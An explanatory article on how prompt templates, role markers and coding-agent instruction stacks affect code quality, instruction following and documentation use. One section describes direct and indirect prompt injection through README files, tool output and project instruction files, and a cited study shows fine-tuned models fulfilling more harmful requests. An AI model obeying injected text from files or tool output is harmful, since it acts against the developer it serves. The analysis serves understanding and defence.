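# How prompt templates affect instruction following and prompt injection in code-generating models

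## What a coding assistant sends to its model

Code-generating models are large language models that write, complete and edit computer programs. Most developers use them through a coding assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Along with the developer's own words, the assistant sends the model rules from the assistant's maker, descriptions of the tools it can call, project files and documentation. A prompt template is the fixed pattern that arranges these parts. It affects how well the model follows instructions and how vulnerable it is to prompt injection, an attack in which text from an outsider changes what the model does. Both effects arise because the model receives the rules it should obey and the material it should only consult through the same input, distinguished only by wording, position and a few labels.

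### One sequence, with labels

That input is a sequence of tokens, integers that index into the model's vocabulary of word fragments and symbols. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how software converts the prompt into input tokens, the model produces output tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text. In the usual design, the model has no separate input for instructions and no component that checks who wrote a sentence.

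A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to continue text from a huge corpus. It will probably complete a half-written function, but it may respond to a request by writing more requests like it. Further training on requests paired with suitable replies turns it into an instruction-tuned model. For chat, those examples are written as a series of messages. Chat models still continue a sequence of tokens, as base models do, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models.

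For autocompletion, editors use a variant of plain continuation called fill-in-the-middle completion. The cursor usually has code on both sides, but the model can only extend a sequence to the right. Training for this task therefore cuts source files into a beginning, a middle and an end, puts the middle last, and separates the pieces with marker tokens. To request a completion, the editor sends the code before the cursor, the code after it and a final marker, and the model writes the missing piece. This prompt has no roles. A comment above the cursor that calls for descending order works as an instruction only because code in the training files tends to match the comments above it. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for prompts that has four roles for chat and a separate "none" label for a single unstructured block. The notation does not allow "none"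 to be mixed with the roles.

The program that calls the model stores a chat as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which attributes its text to the system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A chat template specific to the model then converts the list into one token sequence, with role markers where each message begins or ends. Many of these markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural rather than linguistic meaning.

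The markers work because the model was trained with them, but their form is arbitrary. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. One puts each user message between a pair of instruction markers, and the other starts every message with a marker that identifies the speaker. Hugging Face's guide warns that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse, but it gives no measurement. Larger model families differ just as much. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that changes only the role assigned to otherwise identical text, had to record each model's exact opening and closing markers because families don't necessarily share them.

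### A small request, assembled

Suppose a developer on a Python project types, "Add a ten-second timeout to download_report." The project contains AGENTS.md, a common kind of project instruction file, with rules to run the tests before finishing and not to add dependencies. To make the change, the assistant looks up the documentation for the project's networking library. The page it finds includes advice to pass a timeout on every call and to install a companion package for automatic retries.

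The program that manages all this is called the harness. A model can only produce text, so to open a file or fetch a page it writes a request for a tool call. The harness runs the tool, appends the result (called tool output) to the conversation, and sends everything to the model again. Finding outside text and placing it in the prompt is called retrieval, and here it happens through a tool. Just before the model writes its change, the harness holds roughly the following list, with roles slightly simplified from Bolin's account of Codex.

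| Item | Role | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | developer | Rules on editing, permissions and style | Maker of the harness |
| 2 | user | The two rules from AGENTS.md | Project maintainers |
| 3 | user | Working directory and command shell | Harness, automatically |
| 4 | user | The request for a timeout | Developer |
| 5 | assistant | A call to the documentation tool | Model |
| 6 | tool | The documentation page | Authors of the library |

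Codex gathers "user instructions" (item 2) from several sources into a message with the user role. InfoQ (2026), in its summary of Bolin's post, lists AGENTS.md as part of the input. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code similarly puts its project file, CLAUDE.md, in a user message after the system prompt. The documentation describes the file as context, "not enforced configuration". Users who need to block a command with certainty must use the harness's settings, which the program enforces regardless of the model's output.

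The assistant sends tool definitions in a separate field from the message list. Each definition contains the tool's name, a natural-language description and a schema for its arguments.

The next step is the chat template. OpenAI publicly documents harmony, the template for its gpt-oss models. Every complete message in harmony consists of a start marker (token 200006), a header that names the role, a message marker (token 200008), the text, and normally an end marker (token 200007). Assistant messages also have a channel, which separates internal reasoning from tool calls and from the answer the developer reads. The template turns the example into one unbroken sequence in the following order.

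| Header after the start marker | Text after the message marker | Closing marker |
|---|---|---|
| system | Model identity, dates, reasoning effort, valid channels | end |
| developer | Item 1, then the tool definitions | end |
| user | Item 2, the project rules | end |
| user | Item 3, the environment | end |
| user | Item 4, the request | end |
| assistant, analysis channel | The model's reasoning about what to look up | end |
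| assistant, commentary channel, addressed to the tool | Item 5, the arguments of the call | call |
| name of the tool, addressed to the assistant | Item 6, the documentation page | end |
| assistant | Nothing yet | none |

The last row, which has a start marker and a role but no text, is the generation prompt. It cues the model to begin a reply. Without it, some models continue writing the user's message, according to Hugging Face's guide.

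The developer's request appears under the same header as two texts that the developer did not type, so the role markers do not distinguish it from a project file that anyone with commit rights can edit. The tool definitions have also moved and are now in the same message as the harness's own rules. Codex accepts tools from outside servers that the user has connected, so in this template a tool description written by a server's operator would appear under the developer role. This matters because models are trained to give developer text more authority than user text, and tool output the least.

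The documentation page has the lowest-ranking label here, but another template could give it a different one. A template file on Hugging Face places a tool message inside a user turn and wraps it in a pair of text tags. Alibaba's Qwen model family has a template of this kind. In *Fix tool result format*, a note attached to a code change, a programmer who had overlooked this reports labelling results with a tool header instead. The model ignored the results and kept repeating the same call. The programmer's explanation is that the header never appeared in the model's training data. This is one person's debugging note rather than a controlled test, but it fits the account of roles as learned habits.

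The harness also affects which role a piece of text carries. It could search the documentation before the first request and paste the page it finds beneath the developer's sentence. Text written by strangers would then carry the user role under any template. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small open-source agent, Ark, that uses only system and user messages. Its requests combine the task, the contents of AGENTS.md, a summary of progress and the output of recent tool calls, separated only by plain-text headings. One sentence in Ark's 33-line system prompt instructs the model to treat the project rules as local guidance for that workspace.

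### The instruction stack in five coding agents

Real assistants add far more than the few lines of rules in the example above, and they generally do not show users the assembled request. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted these requests. They installed all 1,911 stable releases that five coding agents had published on the npm package registry before 25 August 2026, each in a fresh container with an empty working directory. They then redirected the agent to a local server in place of the model provider, submitted the same 21-character sentence each time, and stored the first request that the agent addressed to its main model. Some agents first ask a helper model for a session title, so the server returned a stock title and waited for the request to the main model.

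This produced 1,886 captures from Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code and OpenCode. Since the method records what leaves the agent, it also covers Claude Code, whose source code is closed. The researchers call everything the agent contributes the instruction stack. It consists of tool definitions and instruction text, which includes rules, facts about the environment and structural text.

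In the request from Claude Code 2.1.243, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the 74,078 characters. The 20 tool definitions took up 57,346 characters, or 77.4%. The system prompt, which most discussions of hidden instructions focus on, took up 9,517, or about 13%. The description of one tool for coordinating several agents ran to 19,290 characters, longer than all the instruction text combined, although the user's sentence did not ask for such coordination. Tool descriptions also contain rules for the model's behavior. This one restricts the tool to cases where the user has explicitly asked for it, a rule that an audit of the system prompt alone would miss.

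The 0.03% needs some care. It reflects a very short test sentence as much as a long stack. A developer who typed 300 characters into the same release would account for about 0.4% of the request, which is still very little. The other agents vary widely in build:

| Agent, latest release captured | Tool definitions as share of request |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 77.4% |
| Qwen Code | 72.3% |
| OpenCode | 63.2% |
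| Codex | 40.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 18.9% |

Total length ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code. These counts do not measure how strongly any passage affects the model.

Most of the instruction text is in a top-level instruction field or in system and developer messages. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also put instructions in user messages, which hold 14% of the instruction text in Qwen Code's latest release. Both agents sometimes insert an assistant message, which the model never generated, thanking the user for the context. Claude Code lists its skills, packaged instructions that it can load when a task needs them, in a system message after the user's prompt. Because the harness assigns each message's role, the role is a poor record of who wrote the text.

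The stack also changes between releases, though in bursts. Paixão and colleagues could compare 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases. After they masked dates and version numbers, 29% of the pairs differed in some text or tool. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which shrank the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release, a day later, restored the definitions. Other revisions directly concern the code the model writes. A long run of early Claude Code releases instructed the model not to add any comments unless asked. Since release 2.1.154, the instruction has been to match the comment density of the surrounding code. Two developers with the same model and the same request could therefore get differently commented programs because they updated on different days. The study did not test this, because it recorded requests without running the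 models on tasks.

Its largest limitation is that the researchers captured only the first request of a session, in an empty directory, so the captures contain no project file, no retrieved page and no tool output. In the worked example, that leaves out items 2, 5 and 6. In later requests, Codex resends the whole conversation with the new material at the end, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls within a single turn. When the text approaches the model's context limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Ark sends only its four most recent steps along with its summary. Claude Code reloads the main project file after compressing the history, but a rule that the developer gave only in conversation may disappear. First requests do not show how much of a long session consists of outsiders' text.

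### When supplied text takes control

Prompt injection usually enters through text written by outsiders. In direct prompt injection, the person who writes the user message tries to override the instructions of whoever runs the application, for instance to make a public coding helper disclose its hidden rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the assistant but puts text in something the assistant will later read as data, such as a web page, a bug report or a source file. That text changes what the model does for an unsuspecting user. In the worked example, direct injection would arrive through item 4 and indirect injection most obviously through item 6. A line that a contributor slipped into AGENTS.md would reach the model through item 2, under the user's own label.

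Attack success rate, the usual measure of prompt injection, is the share of attempts in which the injected text achieves the attacker's stated goal. A test may count an attempt as successful when the model requests a harmful command, or only when the harness runs it. The second rate can be far lower if the harness asks the user for permission first. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of five will work about 67% of the time. A model can also have a low rate because it ignores all supplied text, which would make it useless for looking things up. The rate therefore means little without a measure of how well the assistant still does its ordinary work.

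Developers seldom record defense against injection as a reason for rewording a stack. Paixão and colleagues found 444 sets of changes in the four open-source agents for which developers gave a reason. Developers cited safety or security, a category that includes protection from prompt injection, for only 13 of them. Developers do not write down every motive, so the count is probably too low.

The problem is harder for a coding assistant than for, say, one that summarises news, because sentences that order the reader to run a command would look out of place in a news article but are common in software projects. Programmers write comments asking others to update a second file whenever they change the first, configuration files list commands to execute, and installation guides consist mostly of commands. In Bolin's walk-through of Codex, the model asks to read the project's README file, and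 the tool output opens with an installation command. The model often should act on such text. A developer who asks for help setting up a project wants the assistant to follow the setup guide, which is a third party's text under the tool role. In the timeout example, both pieces of advice are given in good faith, but the advice to install a companion package conflicts with the project's rule on dependencies. Deleting every imperative sentence would remove that advice, but it would also remove the advice to pass a timeout on every call, which the assistant was looking for.

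Text from the same file can reach the model either as project instructions or as tool output. Anthropic's documentation gives "Run npm test before committing" as an example entry for CLAUDE.md, a project instruction file, but the same sentence could appear in any README. CLAUDE.md can also import the README by reference. If it does, the README's commands arrive in a user message at the start of the session, as part of the project's instructions. Otherwise, they arrive as tool output when the model calls a tool to read the file.

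## How the format of a prompt changes the code a model writes

A harness can send a model the request to add a ten-second timeout to download_report as a plain sentence, a Markdown section or a JSON field, and it can wrap any of these in different role markers. An editor can also skip the chat and send the unfinished function for the model to continue. People call all of these changes of "prompt format", but they affect different things. Changing the layout of the task text doesn't change the model or its chat template. Changing the chat template replaces the markers that the model learned in training. Moving from completion to chat often changes the model as well, because developers tend to use base models for completion and instruction-tuned models for chat.

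### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI researchers wrote by hand and released in 2021. Each prompt contains a function's signature (its name and arguments) and a docstring, the description at the top of a Python function. All but four prompts also give examples of inputs and correct outputs. The model writes the function, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automated unit tests. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt.

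The original prompts are untidy. Most use some kind of arrow in their examples, others format them like a terminal session, and one misspells "for example" as "for examble". To test whether tidier prompts lead to better code, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (*PromptResponse*, 2026) converted all 164 into JSON, Markdown and YAML, a format that marks structure mainly by indentation. They kept the wording, including the spelling mistakes, but gave every converted prompt the same headings in the same order, even when a heading had nothing under it. For a fifth version, they had a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, rewrite the docstrings for clarity.

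The only model tested, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, received each prompt ten times on 10 July 2025 at its default settings. Every request opened a new conversation with the same system message and the same instruction to return only the function and its imports, and only the task text changed.

| Version of HumanEval | Average pass rate | Solved in all ten runs | Failed in all ten runs | Ten identical answers |
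|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Rewritten by the Mistral model | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% | 11.6% |

The pass rate with JSON was 1.5 percentage points higher than with the original, or about two and a half problems out of 164. With YAML it was 1.3 points lower, although the YAML version contains the same fields as the JSON one. Neither difference is statistically significant, and nor is Markdown's. The five versions taken together do differ significantly because of the rewritten prompts, but the version accounts for only about 2% of the variation in pass rates (epsilon-squared of 0.019).

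The drop for the rewritten prompts probably has little to do with format. The number of problems that GPT-4o failed in every run rose from 6 to 30, while the share with mixed results fell slightly. If the new wording had only made GPT-4o less reliable, the share with mixed results should have risen. The consistent failures suggest that the Mistral model changed or dropped some requirements when it rewrote the prompts. Thureck and colleagues checked only a sample of the rewrites. They suggest that the Mistral model may have fitted the text to its own training rather than GPT-4o's. That is also possible, and their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

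Format had a somewhat clearer effect on how much the answers varied. The researchers used ROUGE-L to compare the ten answers to each prompt with one another. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence they share, and 1 means they are identical. Answers were more alike with JSON (an average of 0.842) than with the original (0.787). JSON and YAML both differed significantly from the original, again with small effects (rank correlations of 0.18 and 0.16). Because ROUGE-L measures wording, identical wrong functions score 1, while correct functions score below 1 if their variable names differ.

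Thureck and colleagues think the unchanging headings may act as an anchor, but familiarity with JSON from training is a more plausible explanation, and one they already use for the pass rates. The anchor explanation is weaker because each prompt was run in a fresh conversation, without the other 163 that had the same headings, and the ten answers behind each score all came from one identical text, in the original version as well as in JSON. The researchers also report that the reformatted prompts got answers about 0.2 seconds faster, but they ran the five versions one after another on a single evening, so a change in server load could have produced the same result.

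Other models may react differently. Thureck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which found that prompt layout significantly affected the performance of GPT models. It also found that no layout was best everywhere and that GPT-4 was less sensitive to layout than GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o on short, self-contained problems, using plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML made little difference to whether the code worked.

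### Completion and chat

Base models and instruction-tuned models have different weights, so a comparison of completion with chat can easily become a comparison of two models. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, measured how instruction tuning affects skills the base model already had. They compared the base and instruct versions of two openly released families of code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, at several sizes. Their main comparison covers only infilling and completion, to keep differences in how the models handle instruction formats from affecting it.

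The infilling tests used fill-in-the-middle prompts. One, SAFIM, has 17,720 problems in four programming languages. Another removes single lines from Python classes in the ClassEval benchmark, and the model must reproduce the missing line exactly. In the completion tests, the model received the start of a function with a docstring explaining what it should do. The table gives the percentage of problems that each Qwen model solved, with the base version first.

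| Model size | SAFIM, infilling | ClassEval, infilling | BigCodeBench, completion | ClassEval, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| 7 billion | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| 32 billion | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

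The instruct versions were worse at filling gaps in all but one case and better at completion in every case. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the docstrings. A completion prompt that describes the function in English is already close to an instruction, whereas an infilling prompt depends more on the surrounding code. The ClassEval infilling scores are harder to interpret because they require an exact match, so a model gets no credit for filling the gap with a different but correct line.

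DeepSeek-Coder lost far more on SAFIM. Its largest model, with 33 billion parameters, fell from 64.3% to 11.0%. The base version solved 9,744 problems that the instruct version did not, and the reverse was true of only 238. Some of the other DeepSeek results are unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. The paper highlights a relative loss of 61% for the smallest model on an infilling version of HumanEval, but in its problem-by-problem counts for that test, the instruct version alone solved 103 problems and the base version alone solved 48. The two sets of figures also conflict on which version of the larger DeepSeek models is better on BigCodeBench.

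Two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failed answers by hand. In SAFIM, extra or redundant code accounted for 10% of the sampled failures of the base DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 58% of those of its instruct version. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 22% for both versions in SAFIM, but in the infilling version of HumanEval it rose from 10% for the base version to 48% for the instruct version. The instruct models often wrote past the end of the gap. Chat users may not mind an extra helper function, but an editor inserts the output directly into a file, where extra code can break the program. Some of the loss may be a failure to stop at the right place, which an editor could partly correct by trimming the output, although the researchers had already cleaned up the outputs as well as they could before scoring.

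Chang and colleagues then instruction-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on two public datasets, one after the other, and tested it at 12 stages. The tests included generating code from a written request, which the main comparison left out. After training on only 5% of the first dataset, the model solved 81.7% of HumanEval through a chat template. It solved the same share at the end of training, so a little tuning was apparently enough to get it to answer requests.

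The researchers report that the average generation score rose by 11.68% between the first dataset and the second. Their stage-by-stage results show that nearly all of this gain came from one of the four benchmarks, DS-1000, a set of data science problems, where the average rose from about 13% to 36%. HumanEval gained about two points, and the other two benchmarks fell slightly. For DS-1000, a system prompt told the model to output only the code that belongs after a certain marker, so part of the gain could come from the model following that format better. Over the same training, the average infilling score fell from 66.1% for the base model to 64.6%.

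An earlier benchmark, *CoderUJB* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also showed losses in generation. It contains 2,239 questions from 17 open-source Java projects, with each prompt written in two forms that have the same content. The chat form presents the project context and the task as a message, and the completion form turns them into comments above the unfinished function. CodeLlama-13B, a base model from 2023, succeeded in 21.9% of attempts to write a function for one of these projects, and its instruct version succeeded in 13.3%. In one of the test-writing tasks, the figures were 12.6% and 6.1%. On HumanEval, however, the instruct version scored 50.6% and the base model 35.1%.

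The instruct model's functions were syntactically valid about as often as the base model's (96% against 94%), but only 41% compiled, compared with 63% for the base model. The instruct model wrote valid Java that often did not fit the surrounding project. HumanEval could not have shown this because its problems are not part of a larger project.

Repairing faulty functions gave a more complicated result, which depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one correct answer is

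pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers in 20 attempts, pass@1 is 10% but pass@10 is 76%. In repair, the instruct version of CodeLlama-13B had a slightly lower pass@1 than the base model (4.1% against 4.5%) and a much higher pass@10 (15.7% against 8.4%). It fixed 100 of the 470 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the base model fixed 44. It could reach more of the bugs, though not reliably. A developer who looks at only one suggestion would see no benefit.

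Zeng and colleagues gave completion prompts to the base models and chat prompts to the tuned ones. Because the weights and the format changed together, the results do not show how much each contributed. Running the tuned models on both forms of the same prompt would have isolated the effect of the format.

Tuning can also improve code in ways that pass rates don't measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared the speed of correct solutions to 121 computationally heavy tasks. In most of the model families they tested, the instruct version's correct code ran more efficiently than the base version's. Asking for a fast implementation in the prompt did not consistently improve efficiency further, and it often made the code less correct.

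Chang and colleagues found that the instruct models they tested were better than base models at completing code wherever a docstring explained the goal. They warn that it is therefore too simple for an editor with both autocompletion and chat to send all gaps to a base model and all requests to an instruct model.

### When the chat template does not match training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the desired reply more probable after the text that precedes it. That text includes the template, so the model learns to produce the reply after particular markers and set phrases. A different template makes the input less like the training examples, so the model may show only part of the learned behavior, with no error message to reveal the mismatch.

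Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, a general chat model from Meta. Of their five templates, two had no instruction markers. One of these was minimal, and the other used the standard wording of Alpaca, an early instruction dataset. Two more put either the plain request or the Alpaca wording between Llama's instruction markers. The fifth put the plain request between the markers and added Meta's recommended safety prompt, which asks the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. The researchers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems with each template, using three random seeds, and tested every resulting model with all five templates.

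They also tested the original model, changing only the template and not the weights. It solved 20.3% of the mathematics problems with the plain request between markers. Switching to the minimal template, which lacks the markers, lowered this to 15.3%. Keeping the markers but adding the safety prompt, which is part of the recommended template, lowered it to 6.5%.

After fine-tuning, the effect of a mismatch depended heavily on the pair of templates. A model fine-tuned with the Alpaca wording and no markers solved 34.0% of the problems in the same template but only 6.1% in the minimal one, far fewer than before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned with the minimal template lost just one percentage point when the researchers added instruction markers. It is difficult to tell from reading two templates how much the differences between them will affect a model's performance.

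Lyu and colleagues' main finding concerns safety. They sent each model 400 requests for harmful help and had GPT-4 rate the replies. They call the share of replies that got the worst rating an attack success rate, but the requests came directly from the user and involved no injected text.

| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
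| No fine-tuning | Markers only | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Markers only | Markers only | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Markers and safety prompt | Markers and safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Markers only | Markers and safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics made the model less safe, especially when the training examples included the safety prompt. The best approach was to fine-tune without the safety prompt and add it when the model was used, which kept most of the gain in mathematics. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. It fulfilled 27.0% of the harmful requests when the safety prompt was present in both fine-tuning and use, and 4.5% when it was present only in use, with almost the same mathematics score. Fine-tuning plausibly ties the more compliant behavior to the template in the training examples, so that a different template restores more of the model's earlier caution. Lyu and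 colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism well.

This means that teams that fine-tune a code model can preserve its performance but make it less safe by following the usual advice to keep the template identical in training and use. It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to current code models, because the models tested date from 2023 and the task was arithmetic. The code experiments above do not show how much a template swap alone would change the code that a current model writes, because Thureck and colleagues kept the chat template fixed, and Zeng and colleagues changed it only together with the weights.

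### Run-to-run variation

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working function one time and a broken one the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but lowering it to zero does not remove all variation. Thureck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models on eight reasoning and knowledge tasks with settings that should have made the output repeatable. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

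The HumanEval results allow a rough estimate of how much code scores vary between runs. With the original prompts, GPT-4o sometimes passed and sometimes failed about 35 of the 164 problems. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of those, which is the worst case, the score of a single run would have a standard deviation of about three problems, or 1.8 percentage points. JSON's average advantage was 1.5 points, so a developer who tries each format once and keeps the one that scores higher is mostly choosing at random.

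Ten runs per prompt reduce this noise considerably, but they do not make the 164 problems more representative of other programming work. The lack of a significant gain is also weak evidence that format has no effect, because Thureck and colleagues used a test that treats the five versions as separate groups, although they contain the same problems. Comparing each problem with its own reformatted copy would have been more sensitive.

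The infilling losses are too large for this kind of noise to explain. On SAFIM, the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 2,823 problems that the instruct version did not, while the instruct version solved 643 that the base version did not. This establishes a real difference between those two models, but not that instruction tuning always lowers infilling scores by the same amount. When Chang and colleagues tuned their own model, its SAFIM score was 50.5% after a fifth of the second dataset, 37.4% after two fifths and 48.2% after three fifths. These swings are as large as most of the gaps between the finished Qwen models.

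None of these scores measures whether a model follows a project's rules. HumanEval's tests check what a function returns, so a solution could add a forbidden dependency or break a rule about comments and still pass. A change in prompt layout could therefore affect whether the model follows such rules without changing the pass rate.

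## Supplied documentation against what the model already knows

In the timeout example, the assistant looks up the networking library's documentation, but its model has probably also seen the library many times in training. A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can produce without help from the prompt. If the library's maintainers have since renamed the timeout argument, the code will only work if the model uses the new name from the documentation instead of the one it learned in training.

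Programs call a library's functions through its application programming interface (API). Maintainers regularly add functions, change their arguments or deprecate them (mark them for removal), but models keep suggesting the old versions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API suggestions were deprecated. The obvious remedy is to put current documentation in the prompt, but this only helps if the model follows the documentation over what it learned in training.

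### Defining a conflict

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, give a formal definition of a conflict between context and memory. Let M be a model and q a request. The model's parametric answer is whatever it writes in response to the request alone:

y_PK = M(q)

The experimenter then writes a context c′ that contradicts this answer and sends the request again:

y′ = M(c′, q)

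The new answer is parametric if it matches what the model did before, conflicting if it follows c′, and "other" if it does neither. Suppose a model asked to add up a list calls Python's sum function. The experimenter then repeats the request with a statement that Python no longer has this function. The answer is parametric if the model calls sum again and conflicting if it writes a loop.

Under this definition, the same page can contradict one model's memory and agree with another's, so an experimenter has to run each model without the page first. The definition also does not specify which source is right. Following the documentation is desirable when it is correct, but a model that always did so would also follow documentation that an attacker had falsified.

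When a function was created after the model was trained, its documentation adds information without contradicting what the model learned. The model may still use a similar function from its training data instead.

### Documentation for 270 API changes

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test with real library changes in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes from the release notes of eight Python libraries for data analysis, scientific computing and machine learning, including 118 from SciPy. The maintainers deprecated or removed a function and recommended a replacement in 45 cases, modified a function's name, arguments or return type in 128, and added a new function in 97.

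The 11 models came from four families: DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, GPT-4o mini and small Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose models whose training data ended before December 2023 and library versions released after that date. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating each changed API. In one condition, the prompt only described the change, for example that SciPy had removed its histogram function and that programmers should use NumPy's. In the other, the prompt also contained the documentation page, with the function's arguments and notes on its use.

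Ashik and colleagues used two measures:

adoption rate = programs that adopt the change at least partly / all programs

executable rate = programs that run / programs that adopt the change at least partly

GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change, and it agreed with human annotators on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. A program could count as adopting the change even if it used the new function incorrectly. The researchers then ran every program that passed this check with the library version that introduced the change.

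With the documentation, the average adoption rate rose from 74.64% to 92.87%, and the average executable rate rose from 42.55% to 66.36%. Ashik and colleagues leave programs that ignored the change out of the executable rate, because a program that uses some unrelated function may still run. Their raw counts suggest that about 34% of all programs both adopted the change and ran when the models had only the description, and about 58% did when the models also had the documentation.

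The results of CodeLlama-13B on the 45 deprecations show how much the choice of denominator matters.

| CodeLlama-13B, 45 deprecations | Description only | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that adopted the change | 7 | 40 |
| Of these, programs that ran | 1 | 26 |
| Adoption rate | 15.6% | 88.9% |
| Executable rate | 14.3% | 65.0% |
| Working programs as a share of all 45 | 2.2% | 57.8% |

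The executable rate rose by a factor of about 4.5, while the number of working programs rose from 1 to 26. The first rate is based on only seven programs, so one more success would have doubled it.

On modified APIs, documentation lowered CodeLlama-13B's executable rate from 41.9% to 14.3%. The rate is measured among programs that adopted the change, and documentation increased their number, but that does not explain the drop because the number of working programs also fell, from 44 to 17. GPT-4o mini's rate on the same APIs fell from 77.7% to 70.2%, with working programs falling from 94 to 87. With only one program per API and condition, a difference of seven could be chance, but CodeLlama-13B's drop is too large for that.

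Ashik and colleagues do not explain the drop. The documentation itself probably did not cause it, since the same pages raised the number of working programs from 26 to 68 for the smaller CodeLlama model and from 51 to 64 for the larger one. When the researchers later told CodeLlama-13B to check its code and output only valid Python, its count rose to 77. This suggests the long prompt had disrupted the form of its answers, but it is hard to be sure without seeing the failed programs.

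The three kinds of change differed considerably. The table below averages the published rates over the 11 models, with the description-only figure first and the figure with documentation second.

| Kind of change | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated, with a replacement | 59.2% → 94.7% | 45.7% → 77.2% |
| Modified | 76.9% → 87.1% | 44.4% → 58.2% |
| Newly added | 88.0% → 96.7% | 37.5% → 63.7% |

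Modified APIs were the hardest once the models had the documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with what a model learned in training than a completely new name does. This is plausible, because a new name in the prompt is hard to overlook, whereas a model may give a familiar function the arguments it learned in training.

The good results on deprecations may overstate how reliably the models follow documentation. The researchers count 27 of the 45 cases as involving APIs that predate December 2023, so the models may already have known the replacements. The formal definition of a conflict requires asking each model for its answer without context, but the researchers skipped this step and assumed a conflict in each case without verifying it.

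Larger models generally adopted more of the changes, but their code was not consistently more likely to run. GPT-4o mini did best overall, with an adoption rate of 98.6% and an executable rate of 76.6% when it had the documentation. The four models derived from DeepSeek-R1 did poorly on new APIs, where only 38% to 47% of their programs that adopted the change ran.

### Asking the model to check its own code

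Ashik and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt that contains the documentation. The first, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model reason about the change before it writes code. The second is a self-check. For deprecations, the model must verify that the old function does not appear, that the replacement has all its required arguments and no invented ones, and that the code is valid and runnable. If a check fails, the model must rewrite the program.

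Chain-of-thought prompting alone barely helped. With both additions, the average executable rate rose from 66.4% to about 73.9%, or 7.5 percentage points (the 11.33% given in the paper is the relative increase). Nearly all of the gain came from modified and new APIs. On deprecations, the average rate rose by less than two points, and the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model's rate fell from 77.3% to 66.7%.

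The paper attributes the gain to a second check that catches errors the model missed while writing. But the checklist also spells out requirements that the documentation only implies, such as not using the old function. Listing the same requirements in the prompt without asking the model to check its work might have worked as well. The researchers did not test this, and they never used the self-check without chain-of-thought prompting.

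With both additions, 1,994 of the 2,970 programs adopted the change and ran. Of the rest, 195 did not adopt the change and 781 adopted it but failed to run. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures into categories, and the researchers agreed with its categorization in 45 of the 50 cases they checked.

Among the 195 programs that did not adopt the change, 42.1% omitted it, 16.4% used only the old API and 12.3% mixed old and new. Most of the others called functions that do not exist. In one omission, GPT-4o mini was given the documentation for a new NumPy function, unique_values, but called the older unique and used the new function's name for a variable. For modified APIs, the most common failure was to call the right function but ignore the change to its arguments. Only three of the 195 cases involved deprecations.

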